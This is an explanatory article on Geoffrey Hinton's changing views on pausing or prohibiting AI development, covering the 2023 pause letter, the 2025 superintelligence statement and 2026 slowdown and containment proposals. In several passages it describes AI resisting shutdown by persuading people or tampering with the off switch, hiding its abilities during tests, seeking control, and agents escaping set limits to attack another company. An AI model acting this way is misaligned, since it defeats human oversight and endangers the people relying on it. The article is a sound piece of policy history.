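# Geoffrey Hinton on pausing AI, from the 2023 pause letter to the call for a superintelligence prohibition

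## Three public statements and what each one asked for

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, underlies most of modern artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has warned that AI may come to outthink people and escape their control. He did not sign the best-known call for a pause, in March 2023. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and in September 2026 he backed calls for AI companies to slow down. This is partly a reversal, but Hinton has also given different answers to three separate questions: whether stopping would be wise, whether it could happen, and whether it is worth asking for. What signers agreed to also differed a good deal from one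 document to the next.

Hinton was born in London in 1947. In 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that popularised backpropagation, a method for working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and correcting it. In 2012 he and two students built AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose win in a major competition was a breakthrough for the field, and he joined Google the following year. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had long thought computer models weaker than the human brain, as MIT Sloan reported, but that spring he said he had "suddenly switched" his views, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. He changed his mind because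 of a difference in how machines and people share knowledge. A digital network stores everything it has learned as numbers, the strengths of its connections, so thousands of identical copies can study different material and then pool the results by copying the numbers across. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so they have to pass knowledge on slowly, in words. In a BBC interview cited by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared the networks to 10,000 people who all know at once whatever any one of them learns.

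### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised the first of the three statements, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Its signatories asked every AI lab to "immediately pause" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, strict enough to make a compliant system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

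Most AI work could have continued during the pause. Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause was not meant to stop research in general or the use of products already on the market, and that only a very small group of companies could train systems more powerful than GPT-4. It proposed measuring power by the total computation in a training run. But a lab preparing a run larger than GPT-4's would have had to shelve it immediately.

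The letter was less clear about when the labs could start again. The organisers admitted that the governance work they wanted would take longer than six months, and hoped the pause would build political will for it. But the letter set no test for restarting, so a lab could have waited six months and resumed with the protocols half written. One sentence does say that developers should build powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable, but the drafters did not make this a condition for ending the pause. Two and a half years later, that idea became the main demand of the call for a superintelligence prohibition.

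The institute's staff consulted Bengio and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, while drafting the letter. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates Bengio's signature to 29 March. Hopfield also signed, and the institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Hinton did not sign, mainly because he did not believe a halt could happen.

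### The Statement on AI Risk, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 another non-profit organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a halt or a law, and it sets no deadline. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to admit in public that they took the worst risks seriously, and to show them how many others did.

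Hinton's name is first on the list and Bengio's second, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies would have had to pause some of their work under the pause letter. They could sign this statement because it did not require them to change anything. For the same reason, it suited people who feared AI but thought a pause was hopeless, which was roughly Hinton's position that spring.

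### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the project also has "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Bengio were among the initial signatories, who ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

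The Statement on Superintelligence sets no end date for the prohibition, which would be permanent if scientists never agreed that superintelligence could be built safely or the public never supported building it. The statement does not specify who should impose the prohibition or who would decide that a scientific consensus exists. Only governments can prohibit anything in the ordinary sense.

| | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Statement on Superintelligence |
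|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Date | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| What is to stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months, starting at once | No period | No fixed end |
| Who must act | All AI labs, or governments if the labs fail | Nobody in particular | Nobody named; by implication, governments |
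| What ends the restriction | The passing of time | No restriction to end | Scientific consensus on safety and control, plus public buy-in |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The 2025 demand is much stricter than the pause letter because it could last forever, but it places a much lighter burden on developers, since it applied to nothing anyone had built when it was launched. Two of the people behind it, Bengio and the Future of Life Institute's president, MIT professor Max Tegmark, had just co-authored a paper that scored GPT-5 at 57% of the way to artificial general intelligence, according to the Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. The paper used a well-educated adult as its standard, a far lower bar than superintelligence.

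Because the ban has no end date, the organisers also can't reuse an argument they made in 2023. When people worried that a pause would let other countries catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that.

### What the 2025 text would mean in practice

The best-known critic of the statement was Dean Ball, who called it "counterproductive and silly". He was then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had earlier helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. By November 2026, when he wrote *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), about how AI might reshape society, he was Head of Strategic Futures at OpenAI. His main objection was to the exit clause. He argued that nobody can show a superintelligence is safe without building all or most of one, so a ban that lasts until someone has shown this needs an approved place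 to build it. Governments, which already have armies and police, would run that place, and to Ball this looked like "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

Dean Ball gave a fuller version of his argument against a ban when he debated Max Tegmark in November 2025, in an exchange Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that a ban has to be a law, and that legislators have to define what they are banning. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes code and reasons about law better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would probably be harmless, but feared that a ban using any workable definition of superintelligence would outlaw it. He predicted that officials would in practice draw the line at a version number, allowing GPT-6 but not GPT-7. Only a sanctioned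 group could then do the safety research, he said, which would leave the world with a monopoly or "a global governmental cartel". He also doubted that countries would cooperate well enough to enforce the ban.

The institute's own material gives some support to the complaint about definitions. The note above the statement describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most". (The announcement was released in October 2025, but the institute's website now dates it March 2026.) Ball's imagined mathematician-lawyer-programmer might well meet the "most" standard without meeting the "essentially all" one.

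In the same announcement, Russell wrote that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology whose own developers think it might cause human extinction. His allies were less careful in describing it. Tegmark says a few paragraphs earlier that "experts want to ban it", and the Center for AI Safety called the proposal a moratorium when it reported the launch in its newsletter.

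Under questioning from Ball, however, Tegmark ended up close to Russell. His proposed law would not define superintelligence. Legislators would list the outcomes society will not accept, such as help for terrorists making bioweapons or the overthrow of the government, and each company would have to satisfy independent experts that its system would not produce them, much as drug makers do now. Ball said this was a licensing regime rather than a ban, and Tegmark did not object. They still disagreed about whether it could work. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators never ask for proof that a plane will not crash. They check turbines and other parts against standards that took decades of experience to write, and no equivalent exists for general-purpose AI. He also expected threatened industries to use a powerful regulator to block useful technology, for instance by demanding proof that a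 model will eliminate no jobs. Tegmark replied that learning from accidents worked for cars but fails when even one accident is too many.

Reading the statement as a call for licensing is more practical, but that reading fits only half of the text. The demand for strong public buy-in goes beyond Russell's interpretation. It gives the public something close to a veto, whereas drug regulators do not wait for the public to want a medicine before they approve it.

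The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, interpreted it more narrowly in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He takes the signatories to mean that nobody, under anything like present conditions, should do something with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. Under this interpretation, ordinary AI development would continue, including work on new models. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, had called the statement a "Stop AI" letter while also doubting that even human-level AI would arrive soon. Mowshowitz argued that if Krishnan is right about the timing, any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI companies for years.

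That works as a reply to Krishnan, but it is less reassuring to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, because on that forecast the prohibition would soon halt the largest training runs. The institute's own announcement reports that leading experts put such systems less than ten years away. How much the signatories were asking companies to give up depends on when superintelligence is expected, and they disagreed about that with their critics and sometimes with one another.

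Ball said on X that he would have kept quiet if the signatories had written simply that nobody should ever build superintelligence; he objected to the words "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed the drafters had added that clause to win over people like Ball. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the approach of first establishing that many people want something and working out the detailed plans afterwards. Tegmark compared it to child labour, which reformers set out to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball reasonably answered that a child labour law is far easier to carry out. Still, nobody who signed was vouching for a mechanism, which made the statement easier to sign for someone who doubted that any mechanism would work.

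### The poll behind the campaign

Three days before the statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 US adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should either wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never build it. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute was campaigning on the issue it polled, although an outside firm, Bryson Gillette, ran the interviews between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The firm's own report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), gives a margin of error of 2.2 points and shows that 30% of all respondents said never, which leaves about 34% who would wait for proof.

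Before giving these opinions, respondents read a description of superhuman AI. It mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks" in the same sentence, which seems fair, but it also said that many researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman in perhaps months or even weeks. Since 44% of the sample had used AI tools little or not at all, many were probably forming a view as they answered. But ignorance does not explain the result, since 79% of people who scored well on a quiz about current AI considered possible human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly.

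Tegmark's summary, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, overstates the data. He counted everyone outside the 5%, including people content to let companies proceed through normal business processes and others whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous. The 64% is the safer figure. The same share also backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. That measure is broader than anything in the October statement and closer to the letter Hinton had declined to sign. 67% of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI anyway.

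## Why Hinton rejected a pause, 2023 to mid-2025

Hinton has given two reasons for not signing the pause letter. When news broke on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google, he told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned, PC Gamer reported. Within two days, he also told CNN that a halt would not work because people in China would carry on if people in America stopped.

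The first reason fits his earlier conduct. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's work with the US military. Hinton also objected, but he spoke privately to Google co-founder Sergey Brin instead of signing. The Irish Times' *Why ‘godfather’ of AI Geoffrey Hinton quit Google to speak out* (2023) recounts the episode, along with Bengio's view that Hinton could have stayed at Google and spoken out but was too loyal to do it. Hinton said much the same of himself in PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023), explaining that people who work for a company tend to "self-censor". His restraint looks like a personal rule, since researchers at DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, signed the 2023 pause letter. Courthouse News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset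 that he had not spoken out during a decade in a position of power there.

Loyalty to Google can explain why Hinton did not sign the letter in March, but not why he still had not signed in May, when he no longer worked there and the letter was still collecting signatures. When an interviewer asked him on 9 May why he had not signed, in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he did not mention Google. He said he had thought the request "completely unrealistic". Asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few months earlier, he replied, "Not much, really." He again gave futility as his reason the following year.

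### The EmTech interview and the week around it

Hinton explained his view of petitions most fully on 3 May 2023, at the EmTech Digital conference, in an on-stage interview that MIT Technology Review later released as a podcast. He worried about what happens when people give an AI system a goal and let it set its own intermediate goals. He thought such a system would soon work out that getting more control helps with almost any goal. If it were much cleverer than people, it could get that control by manipulating them, without operating any machinery itself.

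Anyone who believes this has a good reason to want development to stop, and Hinton said that stopping would be "a rational thing to do". But he was sure it would not happen, so he called signing petitions to stop "silly", according to Computerworld. Brown summarised his position similarly in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, writing that a halt might be rational but that expecting one was naive. Two days later, in Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said the danger was existential and close enough to need a great deal of work immediately.

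He was less settled that week on whether stopping would be wise. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes his New York Times interview, in which he said companies should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it". That is close to what the pause letter asked for, but with a condition instead of the six months. Four days later he told PBS News Hour that it would be "a big mistake to stop developing this stuff", because it could do so much good. The same day, according to *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), he tweeted that development should continue, with comparable resources going into safety.

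Hinton's opposition to a pause probably stemmed partly from what he meant by stopping. A company can hold back its largest models and still develop AI for hospitals. In a CNN interview quoted by BigDATAwire (2023), however, Hinton described the letter as a petition "saying we should stop working on AI". The letter asked for much less, so he was partly rejecting a demand it had not made.

By November he was again more sympathetic to stopping. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a radio interview with Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, he said it was "not unreasonable" to think people would be better off without AI, just as they might have been better off without fossil fuels, but added that it was "far too late". Rothman found his position alarming but "at least consistent", unlike that of people who say nobody can stop AI and then sign a letter proposing to stop it. "Consistent" is a fair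 description of Hinton's view on whether AI could be stopped, which hardly changed in two years.

Hinton signed the Statement on AI Risk at the end of May 2023. This was consistent with his rejection of a pause, because the statement called reducing extinction risk a global priority but did not call for a halt. It also supported his request to shift money and talent toward work on AI's dangers. He told PBS that roughly 99% of the money went into developing AI and 1% into its dangers, and that the split should be more like 50-50.

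### Why he thought nobody would stop

Hinton's argument has four premises: companies compete, countries compete, armies want AI, and AI is too useful to give up. His evidence for the first came from his own employer, Google. By his account, Google led the field from about 2017 and kept its language models from the public out of caution. Then OpenAI built similar models with Microsoft's money, Microsoft released them, and Google "didn't have much choice" about following. He concluded that such restraint lasts only while there is a single leader. Once a competitor has launched a product, a company may lose customers every month it waits.

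This is a good argument against relying on one company to hold back voluntarily. It is weaker against the pause letter, which asked all the labs to stop together and governments to step in if they refused. Google had no assurance that Microsoft would wait, and a joint, verified pause is meant to provide that assurance. Governments routinely stop companies from competing in harmful ways, and Hinton wants them to. In *Godfather of AI*, a June 2025 interview on The Diary Of A CEO podcast, he said that capitalism needs strong regulation because companies will do whatever makes them more profit.

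Hinton's argument depends heavily on rivalry between countries. The US government could order Google and Microsoft to stop, but not Chinese companies, and Hinton told CNN that it is "very hard to verify" whether people are complying. Military demand makes an agreement harder still, because the governments that would have to impose a pause want the technology themselves. On The Diary Of A CEO, he said that no country that sells weapons would want to give up a technology so useful for "battle robots". He also pointed out that the European Union's AI rules exempt military uses. He said governments are willing to regulate companies and people, but not themselves. This military argument is probably the most persuasive part of his case, since it applies even to a government that does not particularly fear China.

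His usual example of AI's benefits was medicine. He asked PBS News Hour's viewers whether they would rather see a family doctor who had seen a few thousand patients or one who had seen a few hundred million, including many with the same rare disease as theirs. He also mentioned better solar panels and flood prediction. AI's usefulness is a reason both to expect that nobody will stop developing it and to think that nobody should, which may be why his answers about whether stopping would be wise shifted so much. It is a weak objection to the pause letter, since hospitals and flood forecasters could have kept using AI during the six months.

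Hinton's prediction was about the politics of the time, which can change, and he did not say that a halt was impossible in principle. He told Rothman that a very powerful world government, or a United Nations that really worked, could possibly have stopped AI, although he doubted even that because AI is so useful. In June 2025 he said that people really needed a world government that works, run by intelligent and thoughtful people.

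### "Not the main point"

In February 2024 Hinton spoke at an event in Toronto organised by the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research organisation that he advises. When asked whether AI was moving too fast, he agreed that it was, but said that slowing it down was "not feasible" and "not the main point", according to IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*.

Hinton's new evidence on whether a pause was feasible was the crisis at OpenAI the previous November. The non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed Altman as chief executive, then had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Hinton described this as a situation "slanted entirely in favor of safety" in which "profits still won". If a board with a legal duty to put its mission before profit could not slow a company down, he had reason to doubt that a petition could. But the board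 had accused Altman of a lack of candour, and it was Hinton who interpreted the affair as a contest between safety and profit.

In the second half of his answer, Hinton went further than he had at EmTech, arguing that speed was the wrong way to frame the problem. He said people need to work out how to make AI benevolent, so that it does not want to take over, and that slower development does not achieve this by itself. That is true, but a slowdown would give researchers more time to work it out. Hinton had partly answered this objection in his 2023 PBS interview, where he said that people will learn to control superintelligence by doing many small experiments on it during development, and that philosophers' speculation is no substitute. If so, safety researchers need new systems to study. But they understood so little about the inner workings of GPT-4 that they would still have had plenty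 to study during a pause at that level.

At the same event, Hinton did ask for a restriction. He said the most important regulation would be to stop companies open-sourcing big models, which means publishing them so that anyone can run and retrain them. He compared the practice to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an electronics chain. This proposal faces the same obstacles as a pause, since an American or Canadian ban would not bind a Chinese company, yet he did not call it silly. In his favour, violations would be much easier to detect than under a pause, because publishing a model is a public act.

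Hinton returned to the problem of monitoring on 24 July 2025, in the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*. Sir Richard Dearlove, a co-host and former head of the British intelligence service MI6, suggested a global treaty modelled on the nuclear arms talks of the Cold War. Hinton replied, "I don't think we can do that." He said nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI is mostly good. He added that no country could check what another was developing without access to all its servers, which the other would refuse because inspectors could then "see everything".

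A limit on the largest training runs might need less intrusive checks than that, because such runs take enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. But an inspector who finds a data centre still does not know what its chips are computing, so Hinton's objection partly applies here too.

Hinton did think countries could work together on preventing an AI takeover. He had said so since 2023 and repeated it on One Decision, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to avoid nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no government wants AI to take control from people. If cooperation mainly means sharing research on how to make AI benevolent, this is consistent with his view that rivals would not agree to a halt. A country can share that research without giving up much or inspecting anyone, whereas joining a halt would mean giving up a possible advantage and trusting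 its rivals to do the same.

Hinton also rejected the idea that people could wait and switch AI off later. He said a superintelligent system could persuade whoever was in charge of the off switch not to use it, or might interfere with the mechanism. He compared people now to the owner of a tiger cub, who has to be sure it will not want to kill anyone when it grows up. Because he had ruled out stopping AI either before or after superintelligence arrived, he was left relying on research that, as he admitted, nobody yet knew how to do.

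### A halt in a paper he co-wrote

By then Hinton had co-authored a paper that provides for stopping AI development. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, October 2023) said that governments must be prepared to "pause development in response to worrying capabilities". The pause would apply to exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could get around human control, and would last until adequate protections were ready. A later version of the preprint said that, for such systems, governments must be prepared to "halt their development and deployment" and should build the capacity to do so now. The stronger wording remains in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the version published in Science in May 2024.

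The Science version also proposes strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached set capability milestones and relax if progress slowed. Developers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that their system will not cross agreed red lines. If safety remained too difficult, the authors wrote, "extreme governance measures" would be needed to prevent companies from cutting corners. They thought people who disagree about the pace of AI could still accept such rules, because the strictest ones would never apply if progress stalled.

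The paper had 25 authors, who called it a consensus paper, so Hinton may not have chosen the word "halt" himself. But it does show that he did not oppose all halts. The paper advised governments to prepare to stop development if they saw a specific danger, whereas the pause letter called for labs to stop at once.

Hinton's own premises also count against this plan. A government that refuses to pause because of its rivalry with China has even more reason to continue once its companies have a system with alarming capabilities, since some of these, such as breaking into computer systems, are useful in war. The paper recommends agreements and partnerships between countries but contains little else on international rivalry. It also calls for governments to monitor supercomputers and for outside auditors to have on-site access to models during development. A country could impose these measures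 on its own companies, but they are close to the access that Hinton said in 2025 countries would never grant one another.

### Asking for something unlikely

Asking for a pause could have been reasonable even if Hinton was right that none would happen. People often sign petitions for things they do not expect to get, to show how many people want them or to widen the range of policies that politicians will consider. Hinton partly accepted this in his PBS interview, where he said the letter was "maybe a sensible way of getting media attention" but that a pause was not a sensible thing to ask for.

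No pause had happened six months later, but Tegmark, one of the organisers, considered the letter a success because it had brought concern about AI into the mainstream, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* similarly concluded that the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI, while the White House pressed companies for safety commitments and regulators from Europe to China hurried to finish their rules. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, told Axios that China's approval process for chatbots proves governments can slow AI down if they want to. This partly answers Hinton's point about China, but the process delays public releases, and a Chinese lab could keep training more powerful models while it waited for approval.

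It is hard to say how much of the change in opinion the letter caused, because ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Hinton's own resignation were alarming people in the same months. At least one effect is traceable, since Reuters reported that a committee of EU lawmakers responded to the letter by calling on President Biden to convene a global summit on AI with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the company Inflection AI, thought the letter had done more harm than good. He told Axios that its authors were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Hoffman had a commercial interest in the matter, but his worry is reasonable and would support Hinton's position, because developers who dismiss one demand may be less willing to listen to the next.

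Hinton's own demand for equal resources was not clearly more successful than the call for a pause. A year after he made it, he and his co-authors wrote in Science that "vast resources" were going into making AI more powerful and far less into safety. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. There was little sign that companies would agree to that either, but Hinton kept asking for more safety research anyway.

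## Signing the prohibition and backing a slowdown, October 2025 to December 2026

Hinton was among the best-known signatories when the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law named him in the headline of *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's announcement, by Hardin, quotes 13 people, including Bengio, Russell and Prince Harry, but not Hinton, so the launch did little to explain why he had signed.

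Hinton came closest to an explanation in a clip posted three weeks later, on 14 November, by ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. He says that if we know it cannot be done safely, "we should stop", and that stopping might become possible if the public widely knew this. ControlAI chose where to cut the clip, so it may leave out qualifications he made before or after.

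In July he had told One Decision, "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI." He was talking about AI as a whole, and one of his main reasons was that it has so many good uses. That reason is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because hospitals and schools could keep and improve the AI they have. But the narrower target can't be the whole explanation, because in the same interview he treated superintelligence as coming anyway and said the only hope was for the people with the most resources to build benevolent systems strong enough to control malicious ones.

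In the clip, Hinton also sets a weaker condition than the one he had signed. The statement prohibits building superintelligence while its safety is unknown. In the clip, he says to stop if we know that it cannot be done safely, which leaves open what to do until we know. By his own account, nobody knew in 2025. He did not clearly say what to do in the meantime until the following September.

The more important difference is that in 2023 he thought competition between companies and countries had already settled the outcome, while in the clip he thinks public knowledge could change it. If so, a petition is worth signing even if it will probably fail, because a Nobel laureate's signature helps spread that knowledge.

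One of Hinton's main objections to the pause letter had been China, which American public opinion would not restrain. Part of his answer is that no government wants AI to take control from people. In December 2025, GZERO Media (2025) presented coexistence with superintelligent AI as one of the few areas where governments might work together. Hinton made the argument again on BBC Newsnight in January. According to a summary on the website Stellar Moments, he expected the United States and China to compete fiercely over cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and election deepfakes, but to cooperate on preventing an AI takeover.

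This argument supports a ban on superintelligence better than it would have supported the pause letter. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control loses little by not building it, while pausing at the level of GPT-4 would have meant giving up useful technology. But the argument works only if leaders share Hinton's view of the danger, because a government that thinks it could control superintelligence has a strong reason to build it first.

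### Milder requests, winter and spring

In interviews over the next few months, Hinton mostly asked for less than a prohibition. Around the end of 2025, CNN's Jake Tapper asked him what the government should do about AI. Hinton replied that the "very least" was to make big companies test their chatbots properly before releasing them, citing chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. The Daily Beast's *Godfather of AI Sounds Alarm on Trump's Crazy Tech Strategy* reports that he called President Trump's choice not to regulate AI "crazy".

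He still spoke mainly about research. He told GZERO that developers should try to build AI with something like "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even when it was much cleverer than they are. On Newsnight he said the biggest mistake would be to do too little research on how to live peacefully with such systems. He was "very sad" about what had become of AI and thought superintelligence was roughly ten years away. Even so, he would not undo his own work, because he thought others would have developed the technology without him, perhaps a week later.

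He also told Newsnight that large companies were investing around a trillion dollars in data centres and chips. He did not think subscriptions could ever pay for that, so the companies would have to sell tools that replace workers. His argument makes any halt look harder because, if he is right, the companies had far more money depending on continued progress in 2026 than when he dismissed the pause letter.

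In April he told a conference in Geneva, by video link, that governments needed to regulate AI strictly. He said opponents of regulation describe AI as an accelerator and regulation as a brake. He preferred to compare regulation to a steering wheel, as in the headline of Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). The comparison fits the statement he had signed. According to Hardin's announcement, the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development", which amounts to steering away from superintelligence. The comparison doesn't fit the slowdown he backed in September.

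### Amodei's appeal, September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI's capabilities were growing faster than anyone's ability to understand and control them. He said the industry needed to slow down in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026).

Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, outlines Amodei's three-step plan. Anthropic committed to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams. In the second, leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. Amodei conceded that this would need government support, including waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.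 The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments.

Hinton told ABC Radio in Australia that the appeal was sensible. He said most experts now expected AI to exceed human intelligence within a decade, nobody knew whether people could control such systems, and it would be foolish to build them before solving this. He was treating that uncertainty as reason enough not to build them, as the statement he had signed does. He had taken a similar view in his New York Times interview of May 2023. But in February 2024 he had called slowing down "not feasible", and he now supported a specific plan to do it.

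The plan answers some of his old objections. It does not require anyone to stop, and its first two steps can begin without China. It also came from the head of a leading AI company. In 2023 Hinton had cited Google, which felt forced to follow Microsoft, as evidence that restraint fails. By September 2026 Amodei's rivals were at least talking differently, and Sam Altman said that competition should not be an excuse for recklessness, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, though, and the second step still requires companies to trust one another, as the pause letter did.

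That week Hinton also told CNN that a "kill switch" for AI would not work in the long run. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana had just tried to rush through a bill giving the government power to shut down dangerous systems made by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He used a procedure that needs every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked the bill. Paul wanted more facts first and asked whether every search engine would need a switch.

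Hinton had already argued in July 2025 that a superintelligence could get around an off switch. His argument supports restricting the building of superintelligence, as the October 2025 statement does, rather than counting on shutting it down later. It is no reason to reject Kennedy's bill for present systems, and the words "in the long run" suggest that Hinton accepts this.

### Proof before release

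Hinton described the regulation he wanted in more detail in an interview on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, released on 6 October. At a recent private briefing for US senators, he had heard a proposal he liked, which would require AI companies to prove that a product was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. Huxiu's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), a Chinese account of the episode, says that the briefing left him slightly more optimistic about politics, although he noted that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

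When the host described the choice as racing ahead or stopping completely, Hinton rejected both. He said AI would not stop, because it was too useful and too much money depended on it. He also did not think people should refuse to use it because of the risks. He returned to his steering wheel comparison and said that taxes, rules and incentives should ensure that what is profitable for a company is also useful to society. He gave Amodei's proposal an A, and an A+ for the courage to make it in public. He added that big AI companies usually say they support reasonable regulation but then dislike the actual rules.

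Requiring proof before release would reverse the usual order, in which companies launch a model and fix problems as they appear. But the comparison with drugs is weaker if a model can hide its abilities or act more safely in tests than in real use, a possibility Hinton himself raised on the podcast. Good test results would then prove much less than a good drug trial does, because a drug does not behave better when it is being tested.

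Hinton was asked whether a model that a company had decided not to release could get out by itself. He said that a stored file does nothing, and that the danger begins when the company runs the model to test it. A regulator that rules only on release would act after the danger had begun, so drug-style approval is a weaker measure than the statement he signed, which would prohibit development.

The timing matters more if AI speeds up its own development. On 28 September Hinton had co-signed a paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose other authors included Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. According to Huxiu, the paper examines a feedback loop in which AI writes more of the code and designs more of the experiments for the next generation of AI, which then does the same work faster. The paper calls the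 evidence preliminary and says that shortages of computing power or data, or research tasks that are hard to automate, could slow the loop. On the podcast Hinton said people might have only a year or two to prepare regulation and safety tests. Most of the gain from such a loop could happen inside a company, between releases.

### The containment letter

On 13 October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing a letter that deals with part of this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that the signatories want a new international organisation to write standards for containing models that can hack, and to record containment failures. Containment means keeping a model inside the computer systems where its developer intends it to run. The standards could therefore apply while a company is still testing a model, before any drug-style regulator has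 seen it.

The signatories had a recent example of AI agents escaping the limits OpenAI set for them and attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

In July 2025 Hinton doubted that any treaty could work, because no country would give inspectors access to all its servers. A body that writes standards and records failures needs less access, and some failures become public without inspection, as when a model attacks another company. The letter also fits his view that governments will cooperate to stop AI from getting loose, because none of them wants that to happen. It is likely to be least effective for secret military models. Hacking is one of the areas where he expects the United States and China to compete hardest, and a government that builds a model to break into its rivals' computers won't want to tell them if the model escapes.

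### Huang's objection

The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on the same day as the letter. He said that people were "creating alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) reported that he criticised Trump's opposition to government safeguards. He also used the interview to respond to Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI.

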